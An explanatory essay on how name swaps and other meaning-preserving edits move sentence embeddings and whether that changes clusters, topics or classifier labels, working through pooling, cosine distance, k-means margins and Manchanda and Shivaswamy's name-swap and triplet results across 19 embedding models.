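# How meaning-preserving edits shift sentence embeddings and change clusters and classifications

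## How texts become vectors, and vectors become clusters and labels

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model computes for a sentence or longer text. The numbers are the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a space of several hundred dimensions, and developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, sort the uses of these vectors into three groups: measuring how similar two texts are, which includes clustering; finding documents relevant to a query; and supplying input to another program, such as a text classifier.

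A researcher can use vectors to group ten thousand film summaries by plot without reading them, and a shop can use them to sort its reviews into praise and complaint. Both rely on a vector's position to reflect the plot or opinion in the text. Renaming the heroine of a summary from Elena to Ingrid leaves the plot unchanged but moves the vector, and if the vector moves far enough toward another group, the summary may join that group. How likely this is depends on how the model computes the vector and how the clustering or classification program uses it.

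### From text to vector

One free embedding model, Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so an unusual surname may take several. By default it ignores everything after the 384th token. Each token starts with a fixed vector from a table. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, then revises these vectors layer by layer, and each layer mixes some information from the other tokens into every token's vector. The word "bank" therefore gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan", and replacing a single word also changes the vectors of the words around it.

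The model now has one vector per token and needs one for the whole text. Going from many to one is called pooling, and the usual way is to take the average. For a text of n tokens with vectors x₁ to xₙ, the result is

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which set the pattern for most later models, averages the token vectors by default. It adopted this method after testing two alternatives, which were to use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text or to take the largest value in each dimension. Averaging is still standard, but models built on text-generating networks often use the last token's vector instead. Each token in those networks draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last one draws on the whole text. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compared last-token pooling with plain and weighted averages, using prompts that ask for the text's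 meaning in one word, and the last token did best on both benchmarks.

Averaging loses information, because two quite different sets of token vectors can have the same average, and their texts then get the same embedding. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with a score from 0 (no loss) to 1 (same average, completely different spread). Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the language model BERT averaged 0.396, and GTE-base, an embedding model derived from BERT, averaged 0.018. However, one of the MiniLM embedding models scored worse than the network it came from. all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.100, barely better than the 0.117 of the network it came from, so averaging loses some information in this model, but not a great deal.

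Finally, the model divides the vector by its length, so every text becomes a point at distance 1 from the origin.

### What "close" means

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v. It equals their dot product u·v (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

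Clustering programs mostly work with straight-line distance instead. For vectors of length 1 this makes no difference to which of two texts is nearer, because each measure fixes the other:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 1 + 1 − 2cos θ = 2(1 − cos θ).

*What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) reports an average cosine of 0.774 between all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings of versions of a film summary that differ only in the names of people and countries. For unit vectors, a cosine of 0.774 corresponds to a squared distance of 2 × 0.226 = 0.452, a distance of about 0.67, and an angle of about 39 degrees. For scale, unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart.

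The same paper provides a check on the conversion from cosine to distance. For book summaries, the average cosine was 0.777, which converts to a distance of 0.668. Manchanda and Shivaswamy measured an average distance of 0.642. The measured figure should be slightly lower, because the average of square roots is lower than the square root of the average. Two of their other models show distances of 2.726 and 3.398. Vectors of length 1 cannot be more than 2 apart, so those models evidently do not scale their vectors to length 1, and the formula does not apply to them.

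Models have to be trained to give sentences with similar meanings close vectors. Reimers and Gurevych tested plain BERT on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and human rating, multiplied by 100, was 54.81 for averaged BERT vectors. It was higher, at 61.32, for averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind that ignores context. The base version of their own model, which was trained further on sentence pairs marked as agreeing, contradicting or neither, reached 74.89.

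Most developers now use contrastive training, which needs only pairs of texts that belong together. all-mpnet-base-v2 had about 1.17 billion such pairs. More than 700 million came from Reddit comments, and the rest included duplicate questions, questions with their answers, and scientific papers that cite one another. In each step the model embeds a batch of 1,024 pairs and has to pick out, for each text, its true partner from among the candidates in the batch. Zhang and colleagues give the standard loss, called InfoNCE:

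loss = −log ( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ).

Here s⁺ is the similarity of the text to its partner, each sᵢ⁻ is its similarity to one of the other candidates, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between these similarities. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the true partner scores 0.8. If the other 1,023 candidates all score 0.2, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.99, so the loss is near zero and training changes very little. If they all score 0.6, the fraction drops to about 0.05, and training makes a much larger adjustment to bring the partner closer and move the others away.

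This loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.1 to every similarity leaves it unchanged. A cosine of 0.774 can therefore mean different things in different models, and has to be compared with the cosines of unrelated texts under the same model. The loss also treats every other text in the batch as a mismatch. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) warns that this can give a model misleading training signals when the training data come from classification or clustering tasks, because two texts in a batch may belong to the same class. Training would then push apart texts that should be close together.

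### Three things to do with the vectors

The simplest clustering method is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. The boundary between two neighbouring centres is a flat surface halfway along the line that joins them. A vector's margin is how far it can move towards that boundary before it changes cluster. If a vector lies at distance a from its own centre and b from the next one, and the centres are c apart, the margin is (b² − a²) / 2c. With a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and c = 0.8, the margin is 0.15.

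*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a pipeline that sorts documents into topics and labels them. It starts from sentence embeddings, and all-mpnet-base-v2 was one of the embedding models used in the experiments. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally distant, so the pipeline next applies UMAP, which maps the points into a few dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. HDBSCAN then groups each dense region of points into a cluster and leaves out points in sparse regions as noise. An edit can therefore leave a document with no topic, which cannot happen with k-means.

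For the labels, BERTopic goes back to the words. It joins all documents of a cluster into one long text and weights each word t in cluster c by

W = tf(t,c) × log(1 + A / tf(t)),

where tf(t,c) is how often the word occurs in that cluster, tf(t) how often it occurs in all clusters together, and A the average number of words per cluster. This is class-based TF-IDF, and it favours words that are common in one cluster and scarce elsewhere. Let A be 1,000. A word that occurs 50 times, always in the same cluster, gets a weight of about 152 there. A word that occurs 60 times in that cluster but 600 times overall gets about 59. The name of a recurring character fits the first pattern rather well, so a change of names could alter a topic's label even if no document moved. That would be a different effect from the one at issue here, because the label comes from word counts and the embeddings play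 no direct part in it.

The third use is classification. A frozen-embedding classifier leaves the embedding model unchanged and trains a small model on its embeddings, usually a linear one such as logistic regression. For sentiment, the small model learns a vector w, with one weight for each of the 768 dimensions, and a constant b from labelled examples. A text with embedding x is classified as positive if w·x + b is above zero and negative otherwise. If an edit shifts the embedding by δ, the score changes by w·δ, so a shift at right angles to w doesn't change the score, however large the shift is.

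Reimers and Gurevych found that sentence vectors can perform poorly when compared by cosine and still work well in a classifier. Cosine similarity between plain BERT's start-marker vectors had a correlation of 29.19 with human ratings, against 74.89 for their trained model. When they fitted logistic regression to the same kinds of vector on seven classification tasks, several of them on sentiment, average accuracy was 84.66 per cent for plain BERT and 87.41 per cent for their model. They attribute this to cosine weighting every dimension equally, while a classifier can give more weight to the useful dimensions and less to the rest. By the same reasoning, a large shift in cosine may not affect a classifier's output if it happens mostly in dimensions to which the classifier gives little weight.

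### The argument

The worry about renamed characters can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The edit preserves meaning: it leaves unchanged whatever the clustering or classification is about.
2. The edit moves the text's vector a long way.
3. The movement carries the vector across a boundary, so the output changes.

Conclusion: two texts that the user has every reason to treat alike end up in different clusters or topics, or with different labels.

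In an appendix, Manchanda and Shivaswamy took a short text about a physician studying a patient's heart condition, put twenty different names in the physician's place, and charted the cosine similarity of every pair of versions. The name alone made a visible difference. They reason that when someone clusters documents by topic, changing the names "could lead to different clusters being formed" although the topics are the same, and that a program sorting documents into positive and negative could likewise assign different labels.

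Both statements are about what could happen. The main paper's experiments include three practical tasks, all of which score the similarity of pairs of texts. The first uses 50 triplets, each with a story, the same story retold with new names, and a different story with the old names, to test whether cosine similarity ranks the retelling closer to the original. The second compares machine-written summaries with human-written ones and checks the cosines against human ratings. The third uses cosine to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. None involves clustering or training a sentiment classifier, so the paper has measurements for the second premise but only a conjecture for the third.

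The triplets come closest to filling the gap, because k-means also compares distances. But k-means measures a document's distance to cluster centres, each of which is an average over many documents. If those documents contain many different names, the names should partly cancel out, and a shared name would then draw a document less strongly towards a cluster centre than towards a single story.

The third premise does not follow from the second either. In the k-means example, a shift of 0.67 is more than four times the margin of 0.15. But if the shift pointed in a random direction among 768 dimensions, its component toward the other centre would typically be about 0.67 / √768, or 0.024, which is too small to change the document's cluster. A change of names is unlikely to shift embeddings in a random direction, so its effect has to be measured.

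Meaning-preserving edits can almost certainly change some documents' clusters or labels, because any boundary through a large collection will have documents right next to it, and nearly any edit might move one of them across. How often this happens is a more interesting question, and the answer depends on the experiment. Someone could edit a single document and check it against fixed clusters, or change the names throughout the collection and cluster everything again. In the second case the cluster centres move too, so a document can end up grouped with different documents even if its own vector has barely moved. The phrase "different clusters being formed" suggests the second experiment, while the remark about positive and negative labels reads more naturally as the first.

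## What it means for an edit to preserve meaning

The argument's first premise is that the edit preserves the meaning relevant to the task. Let f(x) be the correct answer for a text x, such as its sentiment or topic, which may differ from a program's output. An edit that turns x into x′ preserves meaning for that task if f(x′) = f(x). If such an edit changes the program's output, the program is wrong about at least one of the two versions, whereas it may be right about both if the correct answer also changes.

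In clustering, the equivalent requirement is that the edited text still belongs with the same documents as before. The requirement refers to other documents because cluster numbers are arbitrary, so a single document has no correct number.

Whether an edit preserves meaning therefore depends on the task. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of inserting random words, which usually doesn't change a text's topic but does change the right answer if the task is to judge grammar.

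### Reference, truth, theme and label

For the sentence "Elena ruined the dinner in Lyon," the reference is the people and places that the words pick out. The truth conditions are the circumstances that would make the sentence true. The theme is its general subject, here a dinner that went wrong. The label is its class in one particular classification task, here negative sentiment.

Replacing Elena with Ingrid changes the reference but not the theme or the sentiment label. If both are real people, it also changes the truth conditions, since Ingrid may not have been in Lyon. Replacing "ruined" with "spoiled" preserves the reference, truth conditions, theme and sentiment label, while replacing it with "saved" preserves only the reference. In a novel, no outside facts can make the new name wrong, so after a consistent name swap the same events still happen to the same character under another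 name.

Two texts can also refer to the same things and have little else in common. Both articles in one pair from *A Multilingual Similarity Dataset for News Article Frame* (2024) are about South Africa and its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, but they frame the country's lockdown very differently.

### Kinds of edit

Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 41 edits in a software tool and judged whether each one preserves a text's label or changes it predictably, for both sentiment and topic. Where an edit could do either, they recorded the more likely result and flagged it as uncertain. For topic, 37 edits preserve the label, and the other four mix texts or concepts. For sentiment, 15 preserve it, 13 probably preserve it and 13 change it. These counts reflect the researchers' judgements of each edit's usual effect, not measurements.

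The table below gives their marks for some common edits, including a few from a second list of edits that are not in the tool. The last column adds what each edit may alter.

| Edit | Sentiment | Topic | What it may alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change names | preserves | preserves | who the text is about; hints of gender, origin or period |
| Change locations | preserves | preserves | the setting, or which event it is |
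| Delete a character | probably preserves | preserves | the word itself, if the result is another word |
| Add an exclamation mark | probably preserves | preserves | emphasis |
| Remove an exclamation mark | probably changes | preserves | emphasis |
| Replace a word with a synonym | preserves | preserves | the sense or strength of the word |
| Replace a word with its antonym | changes | preserves | truth conditions |
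| Change a gendered pronoun | preserves | probably preserves | who did what |
| Translate into another language and back | preserves | preserves | idiom and fine detail |

Some marks are easy to dispute. For example, adding a negation is marked as "probably preserves" sentiment. That may be true of one stray "not" in a long review, but not of a review that consists of "The acting is good." The second list is more precise here, since negating a positive or negative clause is marked as changing the sentiment.

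Readers can tell which word was intended in most typos, but dropping the apostrophe from "it's" produces a different word, "its". Deleting a word is often harmless, though deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a library of 68 edits, most of them intended to preserve meaning, and notes that stripping accents can change the meaning in languages where accents distinguish words.

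Paraphrase changes many words at once, so it is more likely to drop a detail or strengthen a claim. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, is a kind of paraphrase in which nobody controls the changes. Tran notes that the result drifts further from the original when the intermediate language is more distant from the source language.

Changing a text's register, such as from casual to legal, can keep every fact but alter what readers can infer about the writer. *HFL at SemEval-2022 Task 8* (2022) describes a collection of news articles that people compared on seven scales: geography, entities, time, narrative, style, tone and overall similarity. A change of register should mainly affect style and tone. Such a change preserves meaning for a user who groups articles by event, but not for one who wants to tell tabloids from broadsheets.

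### Hard cases

Manchanda and Shivaswamy limit their claim to texts in which the names do not matter. They accept that replacing Albert Einstein's name in an article about him would make little sense, while in a fictional story it hardly matters whether the hero is called James or Michael.

Under the task-relative definition, whether replacing "Einstein" with "Michael" preserves meaning depends on the text as well as the task. An article that explains relativity at length is still about physics after the swap, so the swap preserves meaning for sorting by field but not for finding biographies of Einstein. In a short text such as "Einstein spent his last years in Princeton", only the name indicates physics, so the swap changes the meaning even for sorting by field.

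Fiction is the easiest case. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in comparing plot summaries. It defines narrative similarity by patterns of cause and progression, leaving out names, actors, objects and settings. In its example, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. The closer match is a story in which Alex loses a ring while swimming and Karen brings it back, not one in which Brian hunts for his backpack and finds it himself.

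People find this standard hard to apply. Agreement between the annotators was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although the organisers had kept only cases on which two language models disagreed. A name swap is much easier to judge, because people can see that the plot is unchanged without having to compare two different plots.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy's opening example mixes the effect of changing a name with the effect of changing the wording. It uses three short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same. In the third, Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Of 19 embedding models, 18 gave the two Alejandro stories the higher cosine similarity, despite their different endings. But the Jelani story also rewords the first story ("tenderly inspected the wounded bird"), while the third reuses several of the first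 story's words.

Even in fiction, a name can carry information that matters to the story. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that names both identify individuals and sort them into categories. South Indian names often indicate caste, Kevin suggests a lower social class in Germany, and Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. These associations change over time. If a summary never mentions Sweden, the name Samuelsson may be the only clue that the story is set there. Changing the name doesn't change the plot, but it could mislead a user who sorts stories by country or period.

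An experimenter can try to pick replacement names of the same gender and origin, which would also avoid leaving "she" next to Michael. Software that infers gender or race from names is unreliable for this. Gautam and colleagues cite a test in which the overall error rates of such tools ranged from 4.6 to 86 per cent.

A new name also has a different spelling and may split into a different number of tokens. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested a search model that compares a query with a document token by token. Swapping names in professional profiles changed the search score by 11.4 per cent on average, compared with 13.7 per cent for replacing text with invented strings and 1.5 per cent for changing numerals. The comparison uses five pairs of substitutes for each kind of edit, and an invented string also removes a recognisable name,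 so the results can't separate the effect of spelling from that of social association. They still make it risky to attribute a shift after a name swap to gender or origin.

Changing the country names in a war report changes most of the news in it. In *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) wanted an embedding model that detects such changes. They took 10,000 English articles, had a language model replace the named people, places and organisations, and labelled each result "Somewhat Similar" to its original. Their model groups articles at three levels, and a "Somewhat Similar" pair counts as a match at the two broader levels, theme and topic, but not at the narrowest, the individual news story. The same edit therefore preserves meaning for two of the system's tasks but not for the third. However, they gave every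 altered article this label by rule, and some readers would say that a different war is also a different topic.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy swapped countries only in plot summaries without city names or nationality words, which avoids absurdities such as a Spanish village in France.

Replacing a company name in financial news preserves only part of the meaning. Suppose a news item reports that Lufthansa's shares fell after the company cut its profit forecast. If Air France replaces Lufthansa, the item is still bad news about an airline, but it belongs in a different investor's alerts. If Nestlé replaces Lufthansa, the industry changes too.

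### The case for responding to names

Someone who asks "Where was Arve Furset born?" needs a page about Furset and nobody else, so an embedding that ignored names would be useless for this search. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built a set of such questions and found that search programs based on embeddings did far worse than keyword search. The embedding-based programs handled only common names well, unless they had seen the same form of question in training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) still treats less common entities as a known weakness.

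Companies that merge customer databases have a similar need. Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026), in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, made 2,000 test cases, each with a record, a variant of the same record and a lookalike. "Horizon Technologies Ltd" at "28 King St" should match "Horizon Technologies Limited" at "28 King Street", but not a firm of the same name in Manchester. They counted how often the record's cosine similarity to its variant exceeded its similarity to the lookalike by at least 0.30. With the general-purpose model BGE, this happened in 15.25 per cent of cases before training on similar records and 92.70 per cent afterwards.

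The records were synthetic, and many of the lookalikes had the same name but a different address, so the result is evidence about identifying details in general more than about names. It still shows that a general model can place records of different people or firms too close together for the task.

The case for name sensitivity is therefore strong. Names carry information that many users need, so it is not an error for a vector to move when a name changes. Manchanda and Shivaswamy hold that the cosine between two renamed versions of a story should be close to 1, though they concede that removing names is not ideal where identity matters. Their target is reasonable only for users who don't care about names.

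The reply is that an ordinary embedding model computes one vector before anyone has chosen a task. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, describe the similarity of two texts, as a person rates it, as a weighted sum over separate aspects:

similarity = w₁ sim₁ + w₂ sim₂ + … + wₙ simₙ, with the weights adding up to 1.

When raters give two sentences a single similarity score, each rater weighs the aspects of meaning differently, and the score doesn't show those weights. When Deshpande and colleagues named the aspect to compare, the ratings for the same pair differed by aspect. Two captions about tennis scored 5 out of 5 for similarity in the sport being played and 1 for similarity in the number of people.

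When an edit only swaps names, every other aspect has a similarity of 1. If the names count as completely different, the formula gives a total of 1 minus the weight on names. A rater who gives names a weight of 0.2 would score the pair 0.8, and one who cares only about plot would score it 1. Cosine similarity is not literally a sum of this kind, but training determines how much names affect it, and this is then fixed for everyone who uses the model.

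Some newer models take an instruction along with the text, and *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) lists several that were trained to follow one. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) notes that earlier models of this kind have to embed the whole collection again for each new instruction. People can still disagree when the aspect is named. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024), Tu, Xu and colleagues relabelled part of the C-STS data and found discrepancies on 55 per cent of the items, which they trace to labelling errors, badly defined aspects and unclear instructions.

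So a vector's sensitivity to names is a problem for someone who uses it to sort stories by plot, but it is not a defect in itself. The first premise holds for that user.

### Checking that an edit preserves meaning

The direct way to check whether an edit preserves meaning is to ask people. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes showing judges the original and edited text, having them rate from 1 to 5 whether the meaning is the same, and accepting the edit only if the average rating reaches a set threshold.

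*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) measures separately whether an edit preserves meaning and whether it preserves the label, a difference that a single score can hide. The researchers wanted pairs of internet comments that differ only in whether they mention a certain group, to test programs that detect abusive language. Raters judged whether each rewritten comment was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group, whether it should get the same label, and how close it was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 4. A rewrite passed if it was fluent, no longer mentioned the group, kept its label and scored at least 2 for meaning. An answer of "unsure" counted as a no.

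Name swaps must also keep the text fluent and consistent. Fryer and colleagues note that substituting words in real text can make it incoherent or contradictory when a sentence mentions several people or groups. If the sentence's vector moves after such an edit, the cause may be the incoherence or contradiction rather than the new name.

Human ratings are slow, so Tran used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether edits in the perturber library preserved meaning. It rated 313 pairs of texts, and Tran reported a score for each family of edits. Formatting changes scored 1.00, which means the judge found that all of them preserved meaning. Word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms, scored 0.74. Edits that deliberately change the content averaged 0.15, so the judge was not approving everything.

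Tran also recorded edit distance, the amount of text that changed, because a judgment of "same meaning" is not very informative when the two versions are nearly identical.

These scores come from only six input texts, and one verdict looks doubtful. The judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which probably has a different answer. The catalogue of edits intended to preserve meaning also contains no name swap. Without knowing the task, a judge would have no clear way to decide whether a name swap preserves meaning, because it changes who the text refers to but keeps the plot.

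Several programs that generate edits filter them by cosine similarity between embeddings, as a shortcut for checking meaning. Tran found that this similarity rose and fell with the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57) and so added little as a second check. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37, which Tran calls nearly independent, though that overstates it. A cosine filter has a worse flaw in a study of embedding shift, because it removes the edits that move the vector furthest and so makes the model look stable whether it is or not.

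*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. One of these programs takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and ignores which sense of the word is in use. It may therefore replace "recommend" with "urge" in the review "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 of its replacements in news articles and found that only about 20 per cent fitted the sense of the original word, while 75 per cent were synonyms of some other sense.

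Other attacks use BERT to suggest replacements, and these replacements were worse. Of 30 suggestions for a masked word, on average 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense, 0.06 were antonyms, and nearly all the rest were neither. Chiang and Lee also found that filters based on cosine similarity do not reliably catch bad replacements.

The WordNet attack fooled its classifier on 57 per cent of the test articles, but its replacements often changed the meaning, so the result does not prove that the classifier is fragile. Embedding shifts measured on those articles would mostly reflect those changes in meaning.

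## How far a change of names moves an embedding

The second premise is that the edit moves the vector far. Name swaps in fiction test this well because they don't change the plot and a program can generate thousands of them. Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested 19 embedding models this way, using summaries of films and books.

### The swap experiment

Their program finds every person and country named in a summary and replaces each with a name picked at random from a list. A character keeps the same new name throughout the text. They made 20 versions of each summary and compared every version with every other, which gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 cosines per summary. The score for a model is the average over all pairs of versions i and j and all N summaries s:

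average cosine = (1 / 190N) Σₛ Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(xₛᵢ, xₛⱼ).

The formula printed in the paper sums over every i and every j other than i, which counts each pair twice. Because it still divides by 190N, a model whose embeddings did not change with the name would score 2. All the published scores are below 1, so the error is almost certainly in the formula, not the results.

On film summaries, the averages ranged from 0.681 for msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, a model trained for search, to 0.95 for gte-base. The average was 0.706 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.774 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.779 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Each model's average on book summaries was within about 0.03 of its average on film summaries.

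The procedure probably inflates the movement a little. The program draws from a list of both men's and women's names without regard to gender, so an embedding may shift because of mismatched pronouns as well as the new name.

### How small is the edit?

Plot summaries contain many names, so swapping them changes a noticeable share of the text. The film summaries average 117 words and 8.2 characters or countries. If each name occurred once, the swap would change 7 per cent of the words. Characters are usually mentioned more than once, and at two mentions per name the figure would be 14 per cent. In the paper's example, a 35-word story about a lottery winner with three names, the swap changes four words, or 11 per cent. The share of tokens changed is probably higher.

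The physician text from the paper's appendix is a purer case because only one of its 19 words changes. With paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2, the average cosine between versions was still only 0.75, ranging from 0.64 for Timothy and Luis to 0.87 for Vishwanathan and Yashraj. With Google's Gemini embedding model, the cosines between the same versions were all between 0.90 and 0.95.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy also checked whether replacing other words would move the embedding as far. In each book summary, they replaced as many ordinary words, such as verbs and common nouns, as there were names. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the average cosine similarity was 0.975, compared with 0.777 for the name swaps.

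That comparison somewhat understates the effect of ordinary words, because it sets each edited text against the original, while the name-swap figure compares edited texts with each other. Two texts with different words replaced should be about twice as far apart in squared distance as either is from the original, which would lower the similarity from 0.975 to about 0.95. And if the researchers counted each name once while the swap changed every mention, the control altered fewer words. Doubling the squared distance again to allow for two mentions per name gives roughly 0.90. The shortfall from 1 is then 0.10 for ordinary words and 0.22 for names, so changing names still lowers the similarity more than twice as much per word. The paper doesn't describe the replacement words, and near-synonyms would have moved the vector less than random words.

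Changing the names does not reliably move the embedding of a longer text less. Between the shortest third of the film summaries (22 to 85 words) and the longest third (139 to 249), the average similarity rose from 0.755 to 0.799 for text-embedding-3-large but fell from 0.760 to 0.753 for voyage-3-lite. The kind of text seems to matter more. On the news articles in SummEval, a collection for testing machine-written summaries, embeddings from nine of the eleven models moved less than they had on the film summaries. For text-embedding-3-small, the average similarity was 0.861 on the news articles and 0.742 on the film summaries.

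### People, countries and origins

Most of the movement comes from changing people's names. When the program changed only those names and not the countries, the book average for all-mpnet-base-v2 rose from 0.777 to 0.815. Over the 12 models with results for both runs, the gap between the average and 1 shrank by about a fifth. This figure is rough because the two runs may have used different selections of summaries.

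Replacing Mike with Hiroki could hint at another setting, so the shift in the embedding could reflect a real difference. Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested this by drawing all the replacement names from one country. On book summaries without place names, all-mpnet-base-v2 averaged 0.796 with names from around the world, 0.842 with only Spanish names, 0.840 with only French names and 0.816 with only Indian names.

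Averaged over the 12 models, similarity's shortfall from 1 was 81 per cent as large with Spanish names as with mixed names, and 85 per cent as large with French or Indian names. Using names of a common origin therefore removes less than a fifth of the movement. The clearest exceptions are two multilingual models, distiluse-base-multilingual-cased-v1 and v2, for which using only Indian names cut the shortfall by about a third.

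Each country's list still contains both men's and women's names, so this run holds origin constant but not gender. "Indian" also covers several languages and religions. A run with names of one gender from one region would be a stricter test, and I expect the movement would shrink further but not disappear.

### Names against plot

The cosine between a text and its name-swapped copy shows that the vector moves, but not whether the movement is large compared with the effect of a real difference in plot. Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote 50 triplets of texts to make that comparison. In one, the original has Alejandro run to the store for a cold drink. The retelling has Hiroki dash to the market for one, and in the third text Alejandro has stopped buying cold drinks and only drinks homemade ones. Under msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, the original has a cosine of 0.58 with the retelling and 0.69 with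 the third text, which shares only its hero and subject.

The score for the whole set is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The set has 50 matching pairs (a story and its retelling) and 50 non-matching pairs (a story and a different story with the same names), which makes 2,500 combinations of one matching and one non-matching pair. The AUC is the share of these combinations in which the matching pair has the higher cosine. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is not exactly the share of triplets that a model gets right, because most combinations mix pairs from different triplets.

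The researchers then gave all three texts in each triplet the same names and computed the AUC again. The table lists both AUCs beside the swap cosines.

| Model | Swap cosine, films | Swap cosine, books | AUC, names against plot | AUC, same names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.208 | 0.913 |
| gte-large | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.206 | 0.938 |
| Mistral | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.049 | 0.883 |
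| e5-base-v2 | 0.923 | 0.929 | 0.173 | 0.932 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.276 | 0.933 |
| Gemini | 0.885 | 0.890 | 0.584 | 1.000 |
| distiluse-base-multilingual-cased-v2 | 0.795 | 0.785 | 0.244 | 0.770 |
| distiluse-base-multilingual-cased-v1 | 0.786 | 0.777 | 0.205 | 0.777 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.779 | 0.795 | 0.114 | 0.977 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.774 | 0.777 | 0.233 | 0.856 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.768 | 0.778 | 0.247 | 0.920 |
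| voyage-3-lite | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.134 | 0.899 |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.161 | 0.932 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.038 | 0.896 |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.129 | 0.954 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.046 | 0.800 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.706 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.841 |
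| msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.055 | 0.812 |

With the original names, 18 of the 19 models score below 0.3, much worse than guessing, and the other, Gemini, scores 0.584. With equal names, every model scores at least 0.77.

The second run makes the result convincing. The first run alone could reflect ordinary word overlap, because a retelling uses new words as well as new names, and the non-matching story often reuses words from the original. The opening example with the injured bird has this weakness. The second run changes only the names and keeps the overlap in ordinary words, so the rise from 0.206 to 0.938 for gte-large must come from the names. Deleting the names has a similar effect.

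The triplets are deliberately hard, however. The wrong story shares all the names and the right one shares none, which rarely happens in a real collection outside sequels and series. Some of the wrong stories also stay close to the subject. In one triplet Alice lends Bob money, and in the non-matching story they quarrel over a debt. A user sorting by topic might group these two stories. Another triplet contrasts the companies Amazon and Apple with the Amazon river and a remark about apples, so the shared names refer to different things.

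Manchanda and Shivaswamy conclude that the effect is stronger in shorter triplets, but most of their results show the opposite. Of the 18 models with results by length, 14 have a lower AUC in the longest third of triplets than in the shortest. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the AUC falls from 0.446 in the shortest third to 0.090 in the longest. Each third contains only about 17 triplets, so the evidence for either trend is weak.

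### What a cosine below 1 means

Manchanda and Shivaswamy treat any average below 1 as a sign that names heavily bias the embeddings. Their own results show that this standard has a measurement problem, even for a user who cares only about plot.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy's February 2025 preprint covered 14 of the models. Gemini had the highest swap cosine, and they called it the least biased. The published version adds the two gte models, the two E5 models and Mistral, which all have higher swap cosines than Gemini. But these five score only 0.049 to 0.276 on the triplets, far below Gemini's 0.584. For example, gte-large is one of the models least affected by names as measured by swap cosine, but it is misled on the triplets about as easily as all-mpnet-base-v2.

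The swap cosine is somewhat useful, since its rank correlation with the triplet AUC is about 0.58 across all 19 models. But the five models with swap cosines above 0.9 do no better on the triplets than the models between 0.76 and 0.80.

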